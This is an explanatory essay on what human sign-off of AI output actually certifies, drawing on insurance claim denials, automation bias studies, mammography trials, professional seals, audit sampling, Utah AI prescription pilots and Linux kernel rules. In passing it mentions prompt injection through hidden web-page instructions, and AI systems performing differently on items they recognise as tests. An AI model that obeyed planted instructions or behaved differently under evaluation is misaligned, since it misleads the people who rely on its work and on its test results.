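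Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case, Cigna's lawyers also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said the doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In another filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

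Six patients sued Cigna in California over insurance plans that promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx satisfied this promise. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans, read in their ordinary sense, require more of a medical director than pushing a button to confirm what an algorithm has decided. He added that doctors allegedly spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He also dismissed part of the suit, including all claims over PxDx by three patients, because they had not rebutted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had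 not handled their cases.

No court has yet decided how long Cigna's doctors really spent on their reviews. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the suit. The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can also cover other patients, and the court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

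Cigna's argument is better than the 1.2 seconds suggests, because a computer can check whether a test is on the list for a given diagnosis more reliably than a tired doctor can. If competent doctors drew up the list with care, a second look at each mismatch might add little. But then the medical judgment was made when the list was written, and the patient learns nothing about his own case from the doctor's signature on the letter. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have shown. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified.

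### Enough time and still wrong

No one could have reviewed carefully at the speed Stephan and the Cigna doctors worked. But reviewers who have time also miss errors, partly because of automation bias. A reviewer may follow a wrong suggestion even with the evidence against it in front of her, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a lawyer may accept an AI system's misreading of a case, or never look for a contrary decision that the system left out.

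Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when 1 picture in 100 did. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

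A more accurate AI system can leave fewer errors in the finished work even if its reviewer becomes less attentive. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 items and the reviewer misses 15 percent of them, so 1.5 errors remain on average. A better system makes 1 error in 100 items, and the reviewer, now less attentive, misses 30 percent, so 0.3 remain. But she now removes only 0.7 errors per 100 items instead of 8.5, so as systems improve, her signature represents a smaller improvement on their work.

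In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

More recent work has tested doctors who review text from a language model. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice on every case, while the other got advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 84.9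 percent and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

Training therefore did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. But the study compared good advice with partly bad advice, so some of the gap may be help that the second group did not get. Testing whether bad advice is worse than none requires a condition without AI. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a study of 457 American hospital clinicians, included one. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. A reasonably good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a model that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

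Both experiments used far more bad advice than a good system would give in practice. Their results show how much harm a wrong answer does when it appears, but an overall judgment also has to count the cases where the advice is right.

### Reviewers who help, and reviewers who get in the way

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) found that AI advice did much more good than harm. Seventy clinicians diagnosed difficult cases. Those with ordinary reference tools scored 75 percent. Those who worked with a custom version of GPT scored 85 percent if they saw its opinion first and 82 percent if they gave their own first. The system compared the two opinions and pointed out where they differed.

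In the same study, the AI system alone scored 90 percent. The clinicians' scores did not differ from that by a statistically significant amount, but there was no sign that human review had improved on the AI system alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

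A conscientious reviewer can introduce more errors than she removes. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong. The reviewer catches 80 of those errors, which is very good, but she also wrongly overrules 2 percent of the 9,900 correct decisions, adding 198 new errors. She can avoid this if she can settle the question by looking something up. A lawyer who opens a case and finds that the quotation is missing will very rarely be mistaken, but a doctor who has a different hunch about a diagnosis often will be.

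### What the Swedish radiologists did differently

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which included about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* as *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the score, and on suspicious images the system marked where to look.

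In a screening trial, radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without AI, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings, which screening may have missed, were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm.

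The trial measured how well the whole arrangement worked. It included no deliberately wrong scores to test whether radiologists would follow them, so it does not show that automation bias is confined to the laboratory. Radiologists may sometimes have trusted a low score too much while still finding more cancers overall. But the arrangement differed from signing AI drafts in several ways that probably mattered.

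The radiologists had a narrow, repetitive task. They answered one question about one kind of image, using a system built for that purpose, and had long practice at answering it without help. A lawyer who reviews a brief has to judge dozens of different statements, each of which could be wrong in a different way.

The radiologists also looked at the mammogram itself, so they could compare the AI system's risk score with the image. Someone who reads only an AI-written account of a case, or only PxDx's verdict on a claim, has nothing to compare it with.

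Feedback was also much better in the screening study than it is in legal review. Further tests show whether a woman called back for examination has cancer, and the researchers followed all the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A lawyer may never learn that a brief she approved misquoted a decision unless an opponent or a judge happens to check.

Finally, the AI system directed human attention, but people still decided which patients had to come back. The hospitals saved time on the mammograms least likely to show cancer and kept the second reader for the riskiest. When an AI system drafts and a person approves, the person gets a finished answer with no indication of which parts need careful review.

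### What makes review better

The evidence is mixed for the common suggestion that reviewers should form their own view before they see the AI's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* found that the order made no significant difference. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who first recorded a provisional opinion were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong.

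The German screening program kept more of the AI's good advice by using alerts that were rare enough to take seriously and came after the radiologist had already looked. *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covered more than 460,000 women. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI system rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. These alerts appeared in about 1.5 percent of examinations and led to the discovery of about 200 cancers. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the study is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

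A lawyer can't write a whole brief before reading the AI's draft of it, but she could spend ten minutes noting which decisions she expects to matter and what the other side will rely on. If the draft leaves one of them out, she will notice, whereas she might miss the omission if she read the draft first.

Checking against sources is the remedy with the clearest logic. In *Farris*, Steven Howe spent six hours editing but left three false quotations in place because he never opened the decisions. But the check has to go back to the original source. After Wells Fargo reformed its procedures in late 2010, signers compared the affidavits with figures on a computer screen. HUD's Office of Inspector General still considered this inadequate because the screen showed a compilation and the signers did not check the bank's own books. An AI-generated summary of a case has the same weakness, since it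 may repeat the error the lawyer is trying to find.

Explanations from the AI help reviewers less than one might expect. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, these parts were often plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, which could be due to chance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did reduce blind trust when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

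That suggests a signer should ask for explanations she can check. A link to the sentence that the draft quotes lets her check in seconds whether the sentence exists, while a paragraph on why a precedent is persuasive gives her more text to take on trust.

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert and measure how alert they are. Airports project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage for this purpose. In a 2007 follow-up to the luggage experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. The volunteers then missed fewer rare targets. It is less certain that the effect carries over to long legal or medical documents, since those experiments used pictures.

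A firm can plant known errors in drafts to estimate how many real ones a reviewer misses. Suppose it plants 20 false citations, and the reviewer catches 16 of them along with 8 real errors. If she is equally good at catching both kinds, she caught 80 percent of the real errors, so there were about 10 and about 2 remain. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, and her true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who spots every invented case may still overlook a real case that says the opposite of what the draft claims. The firm also needs an exact record of what it planted so that it can remove everything before filing. Business Guides, the directory publisher, got into trouble because its list of seeds was faulty.

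The case for limits on volume is strongest when workloads are extreme. Nobody can verify a foreclosure affidavit in 18 seconds. Within a reasonable workload, the evidence for a strict cap is weaker. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) studied mammograms from nearly 1.2 million women in England, expecting radiologists to miss more cancers toward the end of a batch, but found no such increase. A sensible limit therefore starts from how long the necessary checks take. If a brief has 40 citations and each takes three minutes to check, one person can check about four briefs in an eight-hour day. An employer that expects 20 briefs a day is accepting that most citations will go unchecked, unless it has a sound way to sample them.

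The work needed to correct an error also affects whether reviewers flag it. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labeling data. Those who had to correct any error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it. Many offices similarly let reviewers approve with one click but require a written justification to refuse.

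### How to tell a review from a formality

Outsiders can rarely watch a signer at work, but they can often get records that help show whether a signature reflects real review. Time per item is the easiest to get, and it is better for detecting a bad review than for confirming a good one. If Cigna's doctors did spend 1.2 seconds on a claim, they did not read the patient's file, but Howe's six hours don't prove that he reviewed well. An average can also mislead, since a reviewer may approve 95 easy items at a glance and spend an hour on each of the other 5, so an auditor should ask for the whole distribution.

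Access to sources is nearly as easy to check. The auditor can ask whether the medical record was open on the reviewer's screen, or whether she downloaded the cases. A reviewer who could not have seen the evidence did not test the work against it. But a reviewer can open a file without reading it, and employees will soon do so if their firm starts counting clicks.

The rate at which reviewers change decisions is the easiest figure to misread and the most tempting to use. If a reviewer changes 1 decision in 100, she may be approving decisions without properly checking them, or the system may be right 99 times in 100. Invented figures for three reviewers, who each checked 1,000 items, illustrate the problem.

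| Reviewer | Errors made by the system | Errors corrected | Correct items wrongly changed | Rate of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good system | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 percent |
| Careless, with a bad system | 100 | 8 | 2 | 1 percent |
| Meddlesome, with a good system | 10 | 1 | 99 | 10 percent |

The first two reviewers have the same entry in the last column, although one left 1 error in the work and the other left 92. The third looks the most diligent but did the most harm relative to the work she was given. Setting a target for the number of changes would make this worse, because a reviewer can meet it by rewording sentences that were fine.

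A shift in how often reviewers change AI output is more informative than the rate alone. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers accepted less than 44 percent of the code that AI tools generated for them. They would probably accept far more from the better systems of late 2026, and a falling rate of changes would then be a good sign. But if the rate falls while the system stays the same and the daily quota doubles, reviewers have probably stopped looking. It also helps to compare reviewers who handle similar work, or to check whether they change items that turn out to be wrong more often than items that turn out to be right.

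To know when human review catches errors, somebody has to find out which items were wrong. Complaints and appeals are a poor guide. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a doctor who wrongly denied 10,000 claims might hear about 500 of them. The most reliable test is to have a competent person who has not seen the first reviewer's decisions recheck a random sample of finished work against the sources, including items nobody has challenged. Van Terheyden got that kind of review from the outside doctor, but only because he had the knowledge and patience to pursue a $350 bill for seven months.

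## How can one person sign for more work than they can check?

If an AI system produces 10,000 items in a day and each takes three minutes to check, one person would need more than 12 working weeks to check them all. To sign for them honestly, she must sign a statement that is true even though she has not seen most of the work. Engineers, auditors and company executives have signed such statements for decades.

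### The engineer's seal

An engineer in charge of a building usually puts her seal, a stamp with her name and license number, on drawings that other people mostly prepared. Under Section 137.33 of the Texas Administrative Code, the seal assures users that the named engineer "performed or directly supervised" the work, and by sealing it she takes "full professional responsibility" for it. Under an Alabama statute, reproduced by the law firm Baker Donelson, the engineer also certifies that she is competent in the subject.

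An engineer may seal work she did not do, but only if she was in *responsible charge* of it, which means direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects her to be involved from conception to completion, and does not accept a review of finished drawings as a substitute. This is stricter than Rule 11, which lets a lawyer sign a brief that a stranger wrote if she inquires into it properly before filing. One reason may be that a drawing doesn't show many of the decisions behind it, such as what the designer assumed about the soil, whereas the argument of a brief has to be on the page.

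Until 2024, North Carolina engineers could exercise responsible charge only over employees. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) dropped that condition and now requires full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. According to North Carolina Construction News, the new tests include whether the engineer knows the scope of the work, can change or reject it while it is in progress, and can answer questions about it. An engineer could meet all three by directing an AI system, but not by receiving its finished plans and stamping them.

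The same board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) tell engineers to keep records of an AI system's inputs and outputs and to be able to reproduce its output without AI. Taken literally, the second requirement is too strict, since engineers already rely on simulations that nobody could work out by hand in a reasonable time. It makes more sense if it means that engineers must be able to test the answer by another method, such as a hand calculation for the most heavily loaded beam. Other states have not gone as far. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees a national position statement on AI, which it had not made law.

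NSPE's ethics board has considered the case of an engineer who used AI-assisted tools to create design documents and then reviewed them "at a high level". In its discussion, NSPE welcomed such tools as long as the engineering "is done professionally". A high-level review does not meet NSPE's own definition of responsible charge.

Sealing other people's work without supervising it is an offense, but the penalties can be mild. A schedule of sanctions published by the Texas Secretary of State in October 2025 sets a reprimand and a $1,500 penalty for it, compared with a two-year suspension and a $2,500 penalty for faking continuing education records. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) included a Houston engineer in its November disciplinary cases, partly for breaking the rule on unsupervised work.

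### Auditors and chief executives

An audit partner is responsible for a team that may spend thousands of hours on one company's accounts. In Britain the partner signs the audit report by name. In the United States the firm signs, and a separate public form names the partner. In the standard American report, the auditors state that they planned their work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and that they examined evidence "on a test basis". Auditing standards define reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance. So an attentive reader knows that the auditors looked at samples and may have missed something.

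Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of US public companies to sign a certificate that they have reviewed the company's financial reports. They also certify that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the reports contain no material falsehood or misleading omission and present the company's finances fairly.

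The rest of the certificate covers how the company produced the report. The officers certify that they are responsible for its internal controls (procedures meant to catch errors and fraud), that they designed the controls so that important information reaches the officers, that they evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. According to a FindLaw guide, the opening words, "I have reviewed", mean officers must read and understand the whole filing, so certifying the controls does not excuse them from reading the report.

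| Signer | Statement about the product | Statement about the process | Hold over the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Takes responsibility for it | Performed or directly supervised the work | Makes or directs the decisions, and can reject work in progress |
| Auditor | Reasonable assurance of no material misstatement | The team followed auditing standards and tested samples | Supervises the team, but does not run the company's bookkeeping |
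| Chief executive | No material falsehood that the officer knows of | The controls exist and the officer has evaluated them | Designed the controls or had them designed, and can change them |

All of these signers claim little about individual items and more about how people produced or tested them. A signer's statement about a process is useful only if she designed the process, watched it or had power over it, because otherwise she is repeating what somebody told her.

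A lawyer who buys an AI tool controls how her office uses it, so she can honestly certify the office's procedure. A certificate about the tool itself would have to come from the vendor, because she did not design the tool and cannot stop the vendor from changing it.

### Certificates that rest on certificates

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies, found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the 2024 figure was 20 percent. Inspectors mostly choose riskier audits, so these figures overstate the problem in the average audit. A poorly supported opinion may also still be right. But the firms had signed all of these opinions, so a reader could not have used the signatures to tell which ones were poorly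 supported.

Company executives also depend on information from below, so many chief executives ask the heads of divisions to sign certificates of their own, and the heads ask the same of the managers under them. The chief executive then knows whom to question if something goes wrong, and managers may take more care over a paper they have signed. But the certificates give the chief executive no new evidence if each person signs only because the person below has signed. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase was part of such a chain and relied on what her staff knew.

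Suppose 100 managers at the bottom of a company each sign a certificate, and each certificate has a 2 percent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Adding three more layers of signatures doesn't change that if none of the new signers look at the accounts. If each new layer does its own check and catches half of the false certificates that reach it, the chance that at least one gets through all three falls to about 22 percent.

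A chain of certificates can also help the person at the top plead ignorance. In 2003 prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the founder and former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. The charges included certifying false accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later a judge in a civil suit found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

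Another section of the Act reduces what officers can gain from not knowing about misconduct. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses from the 12 months after it published the false accounts. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that this applies even if the officers did nothing wrong. This rule sensibly complements the certification, which covers only what the officer knows and what controls she has evaluated. An honest officer has not lied if she misses a fraud, but she must still repay bonuses she earned on false figures.

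### Three hundred clean items

Someone who signs for AI output can check a random sample, as auditors do when they cannot look at everything. Suppose she thoroughly checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 0.05 when *p* is 1 percent. A system that gets 1 percent or more of its outputs wrong would therefore pass this test at most about 1 time in 20, so she can state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

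The sample does not rule out an error rate just under 1 percent, which would mean about 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, though the true rate may be much lower or even zero. Dividing 3 by the size of a sample with no errors gives roughly the highest error rate consistent with that sample.

| Clean random sample | Error rate is below (95 percent confidence) | Errors still possible in the next 10,000 outputs | Checking time at three minutes each |
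|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 300 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1 percent | 100 | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 30 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 10 | 150 hours |

Sampling requires little checking if an error rate of 1 percent is acceptable, and much more if it is not. A hundred wrongful foreclosures do far more harm than a hundred badly labeled holiday photographs. If the signer finds one error in her sample of 300 items, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 percent. She has to report that result and can't keep drawing new samples until one has no errors.

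The calculation also assumes that every output had the same chance of selection. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 outputs are routine and the system gets 0.1 percent of them wrong, while 1,000 are difficult and it gets 20 percent of those wrong. The total is 209 errors, or about 2 percent. If she draws all 300 items from the routine work because it is quicker to check, she has about a 74 percent chance of finding no errors and concluding that the overall error rate is below 1 percent.

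A sample is unreliable if the people under review know in advance what the reviewer will pick. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the oversight board planned to inspect, and its staff then improved the paperwork for some of them. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams. An AI system might likewise perform differently on items it recognizes as tests, so the reviewer should sample from live work after the system has finished it.

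A clean sample, like any test of an AI tool, goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model. The signer also needs a new sample when the work changes, for example when a firm that tested a tool on leases starts using it for patents.

Sampling by batch can mislead her when errors cluster. Suppose a faulty template spoils every document in a batch, and she picks 10 batches at random and checks 30 documents in each. She has checked 300 documents but has only 10 independent observations, and 10 clean batches are compatible with about 26 percent of batches being bad. Drawing the 300 documents individually at random from the whole pile avoids this problem. Even then, a low overall error rate can hide a group for whom the system nearly always fails. If it is wrong about everyone with a condition that affects 1 person in 200, the overall error rate may be only 0.5 percent.

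She may also miss errors in the items she does check. Automation bias and the rarity of errors in a good system make this likely. If she catches only 70 percent of errors and finds none in a sample of 300, the limit on the true error rate is about 1.4 percent. If she catches half, it is 2 percent. Planted errors can help her estimate her miss rate and correct the limit.

Even when the signer does all of this correctly, the result describes the collection as a whole. A patient or litigant usually cares about one document. If that document was not in the sample, the signer can tell them only that it came from a process with a low error rate.

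### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot program that began in Utah on October 5, 2026, moves from checking every item to checking a sample. Nolla Health's AI system can issue a first prescription for acne to an adult who has never seen the company's doctors. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system then chooses from preapproved creams and other topical products, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

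A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes a blog post in which the company promises two independent physicians in the first stage and reviews at least weekly in the second. In the third, it promises a review of a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

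| Stage | What a physician has done when the patient gets the prescription | What the physician could truthfully certify |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Reviewed and approved it | "I looked at this patient's images and answers, and I judge this treatment suitable." |
| Up to 500 patients | Nothing yet | Afterwards: "I have now reviewed this prescription, and it was suitable," or "I have changed it." |
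| Later patients | Nothing, and for most patients nothing later either | "I checked a random sample of this system's prescriptions, found this many errors, and can have it stopped." |

So a physician's name on a prescription would mean something different at each stage. In the second stage, a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before anyone noticed. That may be an acceptable risk for acne, but the company should not describe such a prescription as "physician approved" on the day it goes out. Under the company's plan, nine in ten patients in the third stage will not have a physician look at their case unless something goes wrong or they ask.

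Physicians can still certify the list of treatments used for all the prescriptions. A Texas engineer may seal standard specifications that she did not write if she has reviewed and selected them, and a physician who has approved every treatment on the list is in much the same position. The physician's approval means that each treatment is suitable for some patients with acne, but not that the system chose the right one for this patient or that the patient has acne. If competent physicians wrote Cigna's list and nobody then looked at the patient, Cigna's doctors had the same problem.

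To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News. The patient samples are small for estimating rates of disagreement and harm. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the system meets the agreement requirement, but the true rate of disagreement could be about 10 percent. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. Topical acne treatments rarely do serious harm, so they would probably meet the safety requirement even if the AI system chose badly. The best reason to expect the pilot to be safe is therefore its restricted list of drugs, which doctors have used for decades.

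Disagreement also differs from error, since two good dermatologists may choose different creams. In slides on an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The rate at which clinicians agree with each other is a better standard than a fixed 95 percent. Two physicians could measure that rate by independently reviewing the same Nolla cases, especially if they choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice.

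The strength of the evidence from a sample depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the percentage. If Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a month and the physician checks 10 percent, she sees 20, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 14 percent. If it issues 10,000, she checks 1,000, and the limit falls to 0.3 percent. At the lower volume, she would need 15 months without an error to reach 300 cases. That is longer than the pilot, and the company would have to leave the model unchanged throughout. She should also leave the side effects and escalations out of this calculation because, although they are the right cases to review for safety, they aren't a random sample.

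Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion renews some psychiatric prescriptions, has higher thresholds. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians review the first 250 requests beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. Legion must reach more than 98 percent agreement in the first group and 99 percent in the second. Agreement should be easier to reach on renewals, though, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

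It matters who does the reviewing. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. He told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* pointed out that Doctronic's early results also came from its own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review. Company physicians may be honest, but they know that a low rate of agreement would delay their employer's product. An outside physician who rechecked even 100 of Nolla's cases would make the certificate more credible.

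The Utah Department of Commerce says that its agreements with companies are not endorsements and do not waive liability to patients who are harmed. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether federal law allows an AI system to write a first prescription. That question matters more in the second stage, when no physician approves the prescription before the patient gets it.

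### Signatures made by machines

Teams of AI agents make it even harder to know what one is signing for. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, and it may hand parts of the task to other agents, including ones that another company runs. The person who signs the final report may not know which agents contributed to it, let alone what each one did.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, designed records that could show, after something goes wrong, which company's system released a given output and whether the company named as having delegated the task had authorized the delegation. To identify the system that released an output, the software hosting the agent computes a hash of the output, a short code that changes if any character changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key that the agent cannot use. Anyone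 with the matching public key can later recompute the hash and confirm that this host released exactly this text.

For the second question, Liu and Yu compared three ways of recording the handover of a task between companies. In two of them, only the receiving company signs the record. A thief who steals its key can attach the receiving company's agent to any other company's task and make it look as if the other company had asked for the work. In the third, both companies must sign, so the thief needs both keys. In a small live test, all 30 tasks with genuine records passed verification, and the records added about 5 percent to the time each task took.

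If the keys are safe and the host's software works as it should, a valid signature of this kind proves where a text came from and that it has not been changed since. It proves nothing about quality, because it is calculated only from the key and the characters in the text, whether or not the text is true. If an agent invents a court case and its host signs the output, the signature will verify, but verification will fail if a lawyer later corrects the citation. Liu and Yu say explicitly that the record does not show that an output is safe. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may lead an agent to write something harmful, and the host will sign that too.

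These records would help detect forged signatures, a problem that already affects engineers' seals. Maryland's engineering board, in a notice headed *ATTN: Professional Engineers*, described complaints that people selling designs through the online marketplaces Fiverr and Upwork had used real engineers' seals without permission. A building inspector who could verify a cryptographic seal would catch such a forgery at once. But the same check would pass a seal that a licensed engineer had put on plans she never supervised, because the seal is genuine.

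The two signatures on a handover also need careful interpretation. "Authorized" means that the delegating company's software signed with its key, which it may do automatically, thousands of times a day. Every handover from the first agent to the last can therefore carry valid signatures without any person having looked at anything.

These records can still help a human signer check properly. A complete log lists everything the agents produced, so she can draw a random sample from it. If the log also records the model version, she can tell whether the sample reflects the system now in use. When she finds an error, she can trace it to the agent responsible and recheck that agent's other work. If she can also stop an agent, reject its work and answer questions about the result from the log, she comes close to meeting North Carolina's tests for responsible charge, but the state also requires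 full professional knowledge of the work.

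## What do people certify when AI writes code, police reports or research papers?

Engineers and auditors settled what their signatures meant long before AI, but programmers, police officers and researchers have had to do so in the past few years, after AI drafts were already in use. Linux programmers certify that they have the right to submit their code, California police officers certify that the facts in their reports are true, and researchers accept responsibility for their papers without saying what they checked.

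### The right to hand over code

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. Thousands of programmers send in changes, called patches, and maintainers decide which to accept. Every patch must include a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name and e-mail address.

The line stands for a statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, introduced it in 2004, when the software company SCO was suing IBM over code that SCO said IBM had wrongly put into the kernel. The contributor certifies one of three things, in plain words:

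1. I created at least part of this, and I have the right to submit it under the file's open source license.
2. As far as I know, this builds on work under an open source license that allows me to submit it.
3. Somebody who certified one of these things gave it to me, and I have not changed it.

All three concern where the code came from and who may use it, so a programmer can sign off on a patch that crashes computers without certifying anything false.

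A separate line, "Reviewed-by", covers quality and normally comes from someone other than the author. Under the kernel's guide to submitting patches, a person who adds it states that she has carried out a technical review and knows of no problem that should keep the patch out, but she expressly does not guarantee that the patch works. She therefore certifies her inquiry without warranting the result, a distinction the guide makes more clearly than Rule 11 does.

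The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* currently bars AI agents from adding the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, test its fix and list whatever it could not test, but it must never send anything itself.

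The kernel's rule adds duties to the sign-off without changing what the sign-off certifies. A contributor who signs off on AI code without reading it breaks the rule, but her certificate of origin may still be true.

The certification may also be false, because none of the three options fits code that an AI system wrote from a short prompt. The contributor did not create it, no other person gave it to her, and she rarely knows what earlier work the model drew on. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, uses the same certificate, but its developers reached the opposite conclusion to the kernel's developers. In June 2025 they adopted a policy of declining any contribution they believed to contain AI-generated content. They reasoned that a contributor has to understand the copyright and license status of what she submits, and that this status was unsettled for AI output.

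QEMU's reading is closer to the certificate's wording. But a ban is hard to enforce when nobody can prove who wrote a piece of code, and contributors who ignore the ban have an incentive to hide their use of AI.

### A label that one patch in ten carried

The Linux kernel's developers first tried requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI. At a meeting in late 2025, they agreed that a human must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting rule, which came with Linux 7.0, required patches written with AI help to carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model version.

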